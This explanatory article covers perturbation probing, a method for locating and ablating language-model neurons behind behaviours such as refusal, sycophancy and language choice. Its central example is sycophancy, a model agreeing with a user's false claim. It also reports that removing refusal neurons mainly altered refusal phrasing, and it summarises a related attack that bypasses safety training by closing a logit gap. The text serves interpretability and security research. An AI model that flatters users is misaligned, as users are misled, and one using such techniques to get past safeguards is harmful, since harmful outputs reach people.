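# Perturbation probing: locating the neurons behind a language model's behaviour and testing that they cause it

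## What perturbation probing locates, and what makes a finding causal

Perturbation probing is a technique for finding the neurons, the small computing units inside a language model, that carry a particular behaviour. A researcher alters a prompt so that the behaviour changes, records how each neuron's activity differs between the two versions, and ranks the neurons by how much of the change in output each should account for. The researcher then switches off or overwrites the top-ranked neurons to see whether the behaviour depends on them. Hongliang Liu, Tung-Ling Li and Yuhao Wu, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the method as a preprint in April 2026. They studied behaviours including the refusal of harmful requests, the choice between English and Chinese, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

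Perturbation probing is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes internally and restate it as an algorithm that people can follow. It differs in method and purpose from the similarly named *Perturbation* (2026), in which Rozner and Shain fine-tune a model on a single adversarial example and trace how the change spreads to other examples.

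### The parts of a transformer that the method uses

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of France is London, right?", the logits of "Yes" and "No" for the first token of the reply give a fair indication of whether the model will go along with the mistake.

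Between the prompt and the logits lies a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, has 36 of them, and Liu, Li and Wu did most of their work on it. At each token position the network maintains a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer never replaces this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that the stream is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write in essentially this form:

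stream after layer i = stream before layer i + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between token positions. Through it the word "London" can affect the vector at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately. After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and those comparisons yield the logits. Since everything arrives by addition, a researcher can take the sum apart again and estimate how much any one contributor adds to "No" over "Yes". (Transformers also rescale the vector at several points, which complicates the bookkeeping, on some models badly.)

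The contributors that perturbation probing examines are the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 in each layer and 350,208 in all. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for SwiGLU, a common type of gated feed-forward layer and the one in Qwen3-4B. Each neuron takes two readings from the rescaled residual stream, a gate reading and an input reading, and combines them into a single number:

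activation = Swish(gate reading) × input reading, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The network multiplies the neuron's output vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. The output vector is fixed after training, so only the activation changes between prompts.

That multiplier can be negative in a gated neuron, unlike in older networks, which typically used the ReLU function to turn every negative value into zero. For example, with a gate reading of 2, Swish gives about 1.76, so an input reading of 1.5 makes the activation about 2.64 and an input reading of −1.5 makes it about −2.64. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector, so a neuron whose vector points towards "No" pushes towards "Yes". The weights alone therefore do not determine which answer a neuron pushes towards on a given prompt. A falling activation also need not mean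 that the neuron is having less effect, since a drop from −1 to −3 triples its push in the reverse direction.

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to look for single neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the main obstacle as polysemanticity, which means that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts because a network has more concepts to encode than neurons. Many researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations in a larger set of cleaner features. Arora and colleagues argue that the neurons themselves serve about as well. They studied subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B and found that roughly a hundred feed-forward neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they used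 the neurons' activations than when they used the layer's output, in which the activations have been multiplied into output vectors and summed. They studied a grammatical task on another model and scored neurons with a gradient-based method, so their results don't confirm any of the particular findings of Liu, Li and Wu. But they do make it more credible that a short list of neurons can account for a behaviour, which Liu, Li and Wu assume from the start.

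### Tracking a behaviour and causing it

Suppose a neuron's activation is high whenever the user's premise is false and near zero whenever it is true. This correlation does not show that the neuron makes the model correct the user. Its output vector might point in a direction that does not affect the choice between "Yes" and "No", or later layers might cancel its output. Other neurons might have the same effect, so that the model would give the same answer without it. Swapping a true premise for a false one also changes both the stated fact and whether the user is wrong, and the neuron may be responding to either.

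Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it, and they count changes to the input as interventions. By that standard, the first half of perturbation probing is already an intervention, because it changes the prompt. It shows that the new prompt changed both the neuron and the answer, but not whether it changed the answer by changing the neuron. Testing that requires changing the neuron while holding the prompt fixed.

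Liu, Li and Wu found neurons in Qwen3-4B that respond strongly to whether a prompt is in English or Chinese. When they removed as many as 200 of these neurons, the model still answered English prompts entirely in English. They call neurons readouts when their activation carries information about a behaviour but the behaviour does not depend on it.

An older family of methods, known simply as probing, has the same weakness. These methods train a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's activations. Rozner and Shain list the standard objections: the result is only correlational, the classifier may learn the property on its own instead of finding it in the model, and it will miss anything its form cannot express. Perturbation probing trains no classifier, so it has little in common with these methods beyond the name.

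Researchers intervene on a neuron in two basic ways. In ablation, they remove its contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of texts. If the behaviour weakens, it depended on that neuron, at least on those prompts. In activation patching, they record activations in one run and write them into another, for example from the true-premise prompt into the false-premise prompt. If the answer changes, the patched neurons account for some of the difference between the two runs.

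Neither is foolproof. Arora and colleagues point out that zeroing is the simpler form of ablation but may put the network into a state that it never meets in ordinary use. For gated neurons, for example, zero is just one value in the middle of the range. A more serious problem is that procedures that optimise for a causal effect will tend to find one. Distributed alignment search, for instance, trains on examples to find a direction in the activations whose manipulation changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Rozner and Shain recall that this search achieved substantial causal effects even in randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing.

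Perturbation probing does not optimise in this way, so it avoids the worst of the problem, but it does select neurons. To study refusal, Liu, Li and Wu picked 50 neurons out of 350,208 using 16 prompts, and such a narrow selection can make the neurons' effect look larger than it is. Researchers usually guard against this by running the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and by testing on prompts that were not used in the selection. For example, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how a language model carries out a comparison task, ranks neurons on one set of examples, freezes the top-ranked ones on another, and compares the result with two random draws of the same size.

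### The procedure and its cost

The whole method fits into five steps, here with sycophancy as the example.

1. Measure: choose a number to stand for the behaviour, such as how far the logit of "No" exceeds the logit of "Yes" at the start of the reply to a false claim.
2. Perturb: write a second version of each prompt in which that number should change, for instance by putting a true claim in place of the false one.
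3. Score: run both versions and multiply each neuron's change in activation by the amount that one unit of its activation moves the chosen number, as read from the weights.
4. Intervene: ablate or patch the neurons at the top of the ranking, and see what happens to the number and to the text that the model writes.
5. Diagnose: compute a ratio that compares the last layer's contribution with what the residual stream already holds, as a guide to whether removing neurons could work for this model and this behaviour.

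The ranking takes two forward passes (runs of the text through the network) per prompt. It doesn't need backpropagation, the backward computation used in training and gradient-based methods. With 16 prompts, 32 passes rank all 350,208 neurons. Patching the neurons one at a time would take a separate pass for each, or more than 350,000 for a single prompt. The fourth step adds about 150 passes, run once for the whole set of selected neurons. Liu, Li and Wu report a total of under ten minutes for a 4-billion-parameter model on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor. The timing is their own, but it is easy to believe because fewer than 200 short runs of a small model take little computation.

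The two passes produce only the ranking, and the preprint's summary describes their output as causal hypotheses. In the company's looser account for a general audience, Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, writes that with two passes per prompt the method identifies the neurons "causally responsible" for a behaviour. It does not mention the 150 further passes on which that claim rests. The difference matters in practice because the language neurons passed the first stage but failed the second.

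### Where the method comes from

Most of the ideas behind perturbation probing are older. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues studied which parts of a language model transmit gender bias. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for feed-forward neurons that they linked to particular facts in the model BERT. Like perturbation probing, their method had two stages. They first scored the neurons, then suppressed or amplified the best candidates and checked whether the correct answer became less or more probable.

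Kevin Meng and colleagues followed in 2022 with causal tracing. They corrupted the words that name the subject of a fact, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored internal states from the uncorrupted run to see which ones brought the answer back. Replacing internal states with those from another run is generally called activation patching. Because patching every component separately is slow, later researchers turned to attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* uses it to rank neurons before testing them. Liu, Li and Wu instead calculate a neuron's direct influence on the output from the weights, without a gradient, which saves computation but leaves out any influence the neuron has through later layers.

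Perturbation probing follows directly from the same team's work on logit-gap steering, which Li and Liu published in 2025. According to Unit 42's summary, that work showed that an attacker can get past a model's safety training by closing a measurable gap in its output scores. Perturbation probing starts from the same gap and looks for the neurons that produce it.

The researchers' employer has a commercial interest in whether refusal is easy to disable. The Unit 42 post, published in August 2026, argues that refusal in aligned models depends on a thin layer of neurons that an attacker with access to the model's internals could disable. It concludes that companies also need external filters, and it recommends the firm's own filtering product and assessment service. The measurements may still be sound, but the post omits a result that complicates its argument. In the preprint, removing the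 50 refusal neurons from Qwen3-4B changed the wording of the replies to most of 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only 3 of them. The preprint concludes that the fragile part is a template of phrasing, with more robust safety behaviour underneath.

No independent replication had surfaced by early October 2026. Unit 42's statement that the refusal result "was replicated" refers to a test by the same team on 200 prompts from a second benchmark.

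## Choosing what to measure and how to change the prompt

Before running the model in perturbation probing, the researcher chooses which tokens stand for the behaviour and which two prompts to compare. A neuron's rank depends on both choices, and a poor choice of either produces a list of neurons for some other behaviour.

### The logit gap

Liu, Li and Wu reduce each behaviour to one number, the logit gap. The researcher picks two sets of tokens with which the reply might begin, R and A, one for each way the model could behave, and subtracts one average logit from the other:

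F = (mean logit of the tokens in R) − (mean logit of the tokens in A)

For sycophancy, R contains "No" and A contains "Yes", so a positive gap means the model leans towards correcting the user. For language choice, one set contains Chinese tokens and the other contains English tokens. For refusal, R contains tokens that begin a refusal and A contains tokens that begin an offer to help.

For the prompt "The capital of France is London, right?", Liu, Li and Wu report a gap of +1.24 on Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "No" was e^1.24, or about 3.5, times as likely as "Yes". Replacing London with Paris makes "Yes" the right answer, so the gap should turn negative. If it fell to −3 (an invented figure), changing one word would have moved the gap by 4.24. The next step of the method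 tries to divide that change among the neurons.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a reason to use logits even though probabilities are easier to interpret. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component adds a roughly fixed amount to a logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on a probability, by contrast, depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda calculate that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a neuron that makes the model more likely to give a short answer of either kind.

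The gap has a weakness too. It can shrink because "No" has become less likely or "Yes" more likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits. It will also shrink if an intervention damages the model so badly that all tokens become about equally likely.

Choosing the tokens takes some care because a model's vocabulary typically has separate entries for "No", "no" and "No" with a space in front. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of such variants, so the common forms dominate. Averaging logits gives a form that the model hardly ever uses the same weight as the most common one. For example, suppose R contains "No" with a logit of 20 and "Not" with a logit of 12, and A contains only "Yes" with a logit of 17. The model will most likely begin with "No", but the average for R is 16, so the gap is −1, which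 wrongly indicates agreement.

Taking the highest logit in each set would give +3, which has the right sign. The preprint uses averages, but the caption of one table of refusal results describes the gap as "max-pooled", which means taking the highest. The two versions agree when each set has one token, as with "No" and "Yes", but can differ for the larger sets.

### Whether the first token stands for the reply

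The gap describes a single token, while a refusal or a correction takes a whole reply. Liu, Li and Wu found that the sign of the gap matched what the model went on to write for 94–100% of harmful prompts across three model families.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds because these models refuse most harmful prompts. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts that the team used to find its refusal neurons, so always guessing "it will refuse" would have been right for 88% of them. Prompts that the model might either refuse or answer would make a harder test. The figure also covers only refusal, so a researcher studying sycophancy or language would need to repeat the check.

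Other researchers have found first tokens misleading. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores on multiple-choice questions with the answers that instruction-tuned models then wrote. The scores heavily misrepresented the written answers, most of all where a sensitive topic made refusal likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the first token matched the written answer for only one tested model, Mistral, and warned strongly against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

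One problem is that a model choosing among A, B, C and D may well begin its reply with "My". The scores of the four letters at that position then describe a reply the model won't give. A researcher using perturbation probing can avoid this by reading some replies first and building the token sets from the words they begin with. If a model usually corrects people by starting with "Actually", measuring the gap between the scores of "No" and "Yes" has the same problem as the multiple-choice test.

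Even if a prediction of the first token is correct, that token may matter little to the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The model gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995. Its final answers were correct nearly as often when the researchers forced it to begin with other tokens, down to the twentieth most likely, which had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. In the base model, which has no instruction tuning, correctness fell from 70% to 55% over the same range.

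On maths, a tuned model can have an extremely strong preference for an opening that has almost no bearing on whether it solves the problem. Opening with "Yes" or "No" constrains the rest of the answer somewhat more, but not completely. In one of Liu, Li and Wu's examples, a model with some neurons removed opens with "Yes, that is correct" and goes on to name Paris.

### How far the neurons depend on the tokens

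Liu, Li and Wu also varied the token sets for refusal and counted how many of the top 50 neurons stayed on the list. When they narrowed one set, 78–86% stayed, and when they broadened the other, 54% did. Only 30% (15 neurons) stayed when they used a different refusal token. They regard that last result as proper sensitivity, arguing that using a different token measures something different and should lead to different neurons.

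An overlap of 15 is far above chance, since two lists of 50 drawn at random from 350,208 neurons would share fewer than 0.01 neurons on average. Some turnover is also inevitable because of how the score is calculated. The changes in activation come from the same two runs whichever tokens the researcher picks, but the score's other factor, the neuron's effect on the gap, depends on the stored vectors of the chosen tokens, so a neuron that strongly promotes one way of opening a refusal may do nothing for another.

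But if that is the explanation, the neurons on the list are specific to an opening phrase, not to refusal in general. For someone who wants to know where a model's refusals come from, whatever word they start with, the list is fragile because it loses 35 of its 50 neurons when the word changes. The narrower reading also fits the team's conclusion that the 50 neurons control a phrasing template. "Refusal neurons" therefore seems too broad a name for what the method finds with one choice of tokens.

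One could test how much too broad it is by removing the neurons found with one token and checking whether the gap defined by the other token also shrinks. If it does, the two lists probably contain parts of a shared mechanism; otherwise, the model has separate mechanisms for different phrasings.

Liu, Li and Wu searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for neurons at each of the first four tokens of a refusal. The resulting lists of 50 shared only 1–5 neurons with one another. This suggests separate mechanisms, and they take it as confirmation that each position has an independent circuit. The evidence may be weaker than that, because each position has its own competing tokens and so its own gap, which would make the lists differ somewhat anyway. In both cases, a search at the first token misses most of the neurons that favour the tokens after it.

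Liu, Li and Wu acknowledge that their method is suited to cases where the first token determines which of two options the model chooses. For behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, they write, it finds only readouts.

### What a good prompt change does

The altered prompt should reverse the decision under study and change nothing else, because comparing two runs reveals only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this for activation patching, and the same reasoning applies here. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal the components that deal with the two politicians, but will miss any that work the same way in both runs, such as those that determine that the answer should be a country.

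The partner chosen for a prompt therefore determines what the search can find. In another of their examples, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version locates where the model tracks the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark.

The premise pairs for sycophancy come close to the ideal. Replacing London with Paris changes one word, keeps the grammar and the "right?" at the end, and reverses the correct answer. A single pair will also pick up neurons that respond specifically to London or Paris. Those neurons should matter less over a set of pairs about different facts, since the pairs have little in common except that each contains one false claim and one true one.

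Language pairs are cruder because they change almost every token in the prompt. Asking a question in English and then in Chinese reliably reverses the decision, since a bilingual model normally answers in the language of the question. But the resulting list can include neurons that respond to Chinese characters in the input and don't affect the output language. This may be one reason the language neurons turned out to be readouts. A tighter pair would keep the question in English and change only a closing instruction about which language to answer in.

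Digit swaps, which Liu, Li and Wu used to study what they call math detection, have the opposite problem. They change very little in an arithmetic question, but if both versions are still arithmetic, the model should treat both as maths problems. A neuron that responds to maths would be equally active on both and score close to zero. Liu, Li and Wu report that removing the top-ranked maths neurons had no effect. They attribute this to the way the model carries out the task, but the same result could occur if the digit swaps never reversed the model's decision that the question was maths.

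For refusal, the team respelled keywords in the harmful prompts.

### Facts and social pressure

Even the premise pairs change the social pressure along with the stated fact. A user who says that London is the capital of France is pressing the model to accept a falsehood, whereas the model can agree about Paris without conceding anything. Sycophancy means giving in to that pressure, so a model that answers "Yes" only because it hasn't learned the capital of France is mistaken rather than sycophantic.

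Liu, Li and Wu recognise this confound. They tried three types of prompt change for sycophancy, and each recovered 30–35 of the 50 neurons they had already identified. They conclude that the neurons respond to both factors and belong to a circuit for checking facts under pressure.

That conclusion requires varying the two factors separately in the prompt. For instance, "Is London the capital of France?" keeps the false content but removes the user's stated belief. If a neuron's activity differs as much between the London and Paris versions of this question as between the original pair, the neuron is responding to the fact.

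The preprint's text describes sycophancy prompts and refers the reader to an appendix for the overlaps, but the table in that appendix lists three ways of altering prompts in the refusal study. The table therefore cannot confirm the sycophancy result. The mismatch is easy to overlook because the table's figures, 31, 32 and 36 of 50, are similar to those in the text.

For refusal itself, an overlap of 31–36 is far above chance but well below the 47 of 50 that the team found when they split the prompts in half and kept the same kind of change. Roughly a third of the list therefore depends on how the researcher alters the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda advise testing several kinds of altered prompt, and a cautious user of perturbation probing could do the same and keep only the neurons that recur.

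### Noise in place of a second prompt

A researcher can avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. When they used noise, the effect of patching feed-forward layers on restoring the right answer had a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was barely noticeable when they swapped words instead. Across their variations of the experiment, it was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

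A second task tested whether a smaller model could work out who received an object. Here, noise made one attention component look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't reach on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words instead. They don't dismiss the noise results as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak.

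Noise has a further drawback for the study of a particular behaviour. It disturbs everything in the input at once, so a search based on it tends to find neurons that the whole model needs. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, set out to find exactly those. Their method is easy to confuse with perturbation probing, since they call it "Perturbation-based Causal Identification of Critical Neurons", but it works differently:

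1. They take a single text of 30 tokens, add noise to it 100 times, and record how much each neuron's activation changes on average, ignoring the direction of the change.
2. They set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on.
3. They stop when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has risen tenfold.

In 21 models of between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. Three of the largest models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, and their answers to simple questions turned into rows of backslashes or garbled characters. The abstract overstates the rise in perplexity in a 72-billion-parameter model, giving it as up to 20 orders of magnitude. The paper's results show a rise of that size in Gemma-7B. In the 72-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from about 10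 to about 22,400, which is still a complete collapse. Qin and colleagues also use "neuron" in a broader sense than Liu, Li and Wu, counting more than 1.1 billion in the 72-billion-parameter model.

The search by Qin and colleagues returned the same neurons for any text longer than about ten tokens, whether a news report or a biography, and in five languages. They present this as a strength, which it is for their purpose. In a study of sycophancy it would be a sign of failure, because the list should change when the behaviour does. Perturbation probing should produce more specific lists, because its paired prompts hold most of the input constant and its token sets count only a neuron's effect on one particular choice.

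Neither feature fully rules out general-purpose neurons. Removing a neuron that the whole model needs would also shrink the gap between "No" and "Yes", so a researcher who sees the gap shrink still has to check that the model can write normally.

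## Scoring every neuron: signed importance

Once the token sets and prompt pairs are ready, Liu, Li and Wu give every neuron a score called signed importance. The score estimates how much of the change in the logit gap comes directly from that neuron.

### Splitting the gap into neurons

The comparison that yields a token's logit is a dot product. The model multiplies the final vector of the residual stream by the token's stored vector, which researchers call its unembedding vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The logit gap is one average of such dot products minus another, so a researcher can average and subtract the stored vectors first and take a single dot product afterwards:

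d_F = (mean unembedding vector of the tokens in R) − (mean unembedding vector of the tokens in A)

F = d_F · h

Here h is the final vector of the stream at the end of the prompt, ignoring for now the rescaling just before the logits. Liu, Li and Wu call d_F the behavioural direction. For sycophancy, it is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Yes". The step works because F is a difference of averages. If F used the highest logit in each set instead, the direction would change whenever a different token had the highest logit.

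Since the stream is a running sum, h is the embedding of the last token (the vector with which the stream starts) plus the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer. Each feed-forward output is in turn a sum over neurons, in which the activation a_n scales the fixed output vector w_n. Putting this into the equation for F gives

F = d_F · (embedding + attention outputs) + Σ c_n a_n, where c_n = d_F · w_n

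The number c_n is the neuron's coupling. It depends only on the weights and the chosen tokens, so it is the same for every prompt. A coupling of 0.5 means that each extra unit of activation adds 0.5 to the gap.

The altered prompt has an equation of the same form with the same couplings. Subtracting the original from it leaves

ΔF = d_F · (change in attention outputs) + Σ c_n Δa_n

The embedding drops out if both prompts end with the same token, as they normally do. Liu, Li and Wu also drop the attention term, which leaves ΔF ≈ Σ c_n Δa_n, and they take each neuron's term in that sum as its score:

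I_n = c_n Δa_n

In a table caption, the preprint describes the shortened equation as exact for the projection d_F · h. For a change of prompt, that is true only if the attention outputs add nothing to the difference, and they can add nearly all of it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses Qwen3-4B's answers in a task where the model must learn invented labels from a dozen examples. Replacing the final sentence with one from the other class changed the gap between the two labels by −1.33. The attention layers from the 22nd onwards directly contributed −1.48 to this change, while the late feed-forward layers contributed +0.25, so a sum over those late neurons alone would have had the wrong sign.

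Leaving out attention doesn't change the order of the neurons, because the missing term is not part of any neuron's score. But the scores then needn't add up to the change in the gap, so a score of −1 when the gap changes by −4 does not show that the neuron accounts for a quarter of the behaviour.

### The ranking and the choice of 50

In practice the scoring goes as follows.

1. Compute d_F from the unembedding vectors, and from it the coupling of every neuron. This uses each output weight once, just as the model does whenever it processes a token, so it costs next to nothing.
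2. Run both versions of each prompt and record the activation of every neuron at the last token.
3. For each pair, subtract the original activation from the altered one and multiply by the coupling.
4. Combine the results from all the pairs into one score per neuron.
5. Sort the neurons by the absolute value of the score and keep the top 50.

The activations have to come from the last token because the model computes the first token of its reply there. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that only components at that position can act on the logits directly. Anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to reach the last one. A neuron that fires on the word "London" in the middle of the prompt may be essential to the correction, but the score doesn't include its activation at that word.

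Liu, Li and Wu chose the number 50 based on ablation results. They removed between 1 and 300 of the top-ranked refusal neurons from Qwen3-4B and fitted an S-shaped curve to the reduction in the gap. They report that the effect saturated at around 37 neurons, and they rounded up. They used the same 16 prompts to find the neurons and to plot this curve. The published scores have no obvious cutoff. Among the top 20 refusal neurons, they fall from about 2.06 to 0.32 in absolute value, and the first five make up half of the total.

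The preprint then lists 50 neurons for each of the eight behaviours it studies on this model. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 284 rather than 37. A list of 50 might therefore cover most of one mechanism but only a small part of another, so it is safer to treat 50 as a convention than as the size of a circuit.

### Five neurons

In an invented example to illustrate the score, the original prompt contains the false claim about London and the altered prompt contains the true claim about Paris, so a positive gap favours "No". The last column gives the predicted direct effect on the original prompt of removing the neuron. This is −c × a, because removal takes away the neuron's whole contribution, c × a.

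| Neuron | Coupling c | Activation, original | Activation, altered | Change Δa | Score c × Δa | Predicted effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| B | −0.4 | −3 | −0.5 | +2.5 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| C | −0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 1 | 9 | +8 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| E | 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Together the five contribute 6.18 to the gap on the original prompt and 2.52 on the altered one. The difference, −3.66, is the sum of the scores.

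D's activation jumps by 8 units, but this moves the gap by only 0.16 because D's output vector is almost at right angles to the behavioural direction. Ranking neurons only by how much their activations changed would put D first by a wide margin. The coupling improves the ranking mainly by filtering out such neurons, and this takes no extra runs of the model.

B and C tie because they lower the gap by the same amount, but they do so for different reasons. B supports "No" on the false claim and nearly stops doing so on the true one, whereas C only becomes active on the true claim, where it supports "Yes". Removing C from the original run would therefore do nothing, but setting either neuron back to its original activation during the altered run should raise the gap by 1.0.

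E contributes most to the "No" on the original prompt, but it scores zero because it contributes just as much on the altered one. It might favour "No" after any question ending in "right?". A researcher who wants to explain why the model answers the two prompts differently can ignore E, but one who wants to know which neurons the correction depends on would miss the most important one by leaving E out.

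The score and the predicted effect of removal differ by the neuron's contribution on the altered prompt:

c Δa = −c × (original activation) + c × (altered activation)

The two numbers agree when the altered prompt silences the neuron. They are close for A and B, which nearly go quiet, and far apart for C and E. Since both numbers come from the same two runs, a researcher can list them side by side without running the model again and see which high-scoring neurons resemble C. Liu, Li and Wu use both numbers, ranking neurons by the score and then predicting the effect of ablation from the original activations.

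Neurons like C may help explain why removing the language neurons had no effect. A neuron that is silent on English prompts and active on Chinese ones can score highly, yet removing it changes nothing while the model is answering in English. Liu, Li and Wu instead suggest that these neurons respond strongly but have very low coupling, like D. That explanation fits the ranking less well, because low coupling also lowers the score. When they repeated the ablation in the Chinese-to-English direction on Qwen2.5-3B, it again had no effect, so silence on English prompts can't be the whole explanation there.

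### What the signs mean

A neuron contributes c × a to the gap, so the sign of its contribution depends on the signs of both its coupling c and its activation a. Neuron A supports "No" because its coupling and activation are both positive, and neuron B supports it because both are negative. A neuron with a negative coupling works against "No" whenever its activation is positive, as C does on the altered prompt.

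Negative activations can be large enough to matter in gated networks. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose activation reached +2.76 on program code full of comparison and negation operators, where it promoted words such as "negative" and "positive". The same neuron's activation was −4.53 on a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city".

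Liu, Li and Wu nevertheless name their refusal neurons by the sign of the coupling. They call the 22 with a positive coupling "gatekeepers", which promote refusal, and the 28 with a negative coupling "amplifiers", which suppress compliance. By this rule B and C are both amplifiers. The name suits B, which keeps the gap higher on the original prompt, but C has no effect on that prompt and lowers the gap on the altered one. Checking the labels requires the activations.

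Even with the activations, the coupling can't distinguish promoting refusal from suppressing compliance, because it is the output vector's dot product with the refusal tokens minus its dot product with the compliance tokens. A coupling of −0.4 could mean that the output vector lowers the refusal tokens by 0.4 or that it raises the compliance tokens by 0.4. Reporting the two dot products separately would show which, again without running the model.

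A more basic problem is that the sign of the coupling is arbitrary. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* notes that a gated neuron behaves the same if the signs of its input weights and output vector are both reversed. Reversing them for neuron A would turn its coupling into −0.5 and its activations into −4 and −1. Its push would still be 2.0 and its score still −1.5, but its label would change from gatekeeper to amplifier. The label therefore depends on which of the two equivalent versions training produced.

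Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, and nothing in the arithmetic favours either version of a neuron. The signs of the couplings in a list of 50 should therefore look like 50 coin tosses, which give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 28 about 48% of the time. Liu, Li and Wu also report that 13 of the top 20 neurons are amplifiers and take this as confirming an imbalance between the two groups, but 20 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. They found both groups in the other behaviours whose neurons passed the ablation test, which coin tosses would also produce.

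The groups may still differ in some other way, but the signs are not evidence that refusal has two arms. Sorting the neurons by the sign of c × a on the original prompt would be more informative, since reversing the weights leaves that sign unchanged.

### Root mean squares and negative scores

Unlike the sign of the coupling, the sign of the score is meaningful. It is negative if the neuron helped lower the gap when the prompt changed, and positive if the neuron worked against that drop. The preprint is inconsistent about how it combines a neuron's scores from different prompt pairs into one.

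The paper's Algorithm 1 takes the root mean square of the scores, which is the square root of the average of their squares. The result can't be negative, yet every score in the published table of the top 20 refusal neurons is negative. The table may show ordinary averages, or root mean squares to which the researchers later added a sign.

Ranking neurons by root mean square instead of average score can change the order. If a neuron scores +1 on half of the prompt pairs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which would put it at the bottom of the list. Its root mean square is 1, the same as for a neuron that scores −1 every time. The root mean square therefore ranks neurons highly if they react strongly but inconsistently, perhaps to particular words in the prompts. Anyone repeating the work should report both measures, along with the share of pairs on which each neuron's score has its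 usual sign.

Sorting by absolute value also mixes neurons of both signs. A sixth neuron, F, with a coupling of 0.5 and an activation that rises from 1 to 4, would score +1.5 and tie with A for first place, even though it raised the gap while the total gap fell. Liu, Li and Wu credit signed importance with separating neurons that push from neurons that pull, but a ranking by absolute value ignores that distinction.

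The top 20 neurons all have negative scores. Negative scores were more likely than positive ones because the altered prompts were meant to lower the gap, and the strongest neurons may all have moved with it. The researchers may also have filtered the list by sign in a step that the algorithm leaves out. For a behaviour with strong neurons of both signs, the list would include both unless it was filtered.

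### Effects through later layers

Everything so far concerns a neuron's direct effect, which *The Hydra Effect* defines as the effect on the output of changing one component while holding all the others fixed. A neuron can also have an indirect effect, because it adds to the stream that later layers take as input and so may change their outputs. The total effect includes both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, notes that comparing a vector with the unembedding vectors measures only its direct effect, and that measuring the indirect effect requires an intervention.

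The direct contribution of a group of layers can be much smaller than the effect of patching them. In the invented-label task, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* patched the attention outputs of the 22nd to 30th layers of Qwen3-4B, which accounted for −1.10 of the change of −1.33. Their direct contribution was only −0.36. These layers find the right label in the prompt and move it to the final position, where attention heads in the last six layers read it and write most of the answer. A direct score therefore attributes most of the effect to the heads that write the answer, although the earlier layers found the label.

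Signed importance favours neurons that change the logit directly over earlier neurons that act through them. For example, a neuron in the middle of the network might detect a false premise and switch on ten neurons near the end, which raise the logit of "No". Those ten get high scores because their activation changes already include the first neuron's effect, while the first neuron may score almost nothing. Neurons in the same layer don't influence one another, because they all receive the same input.

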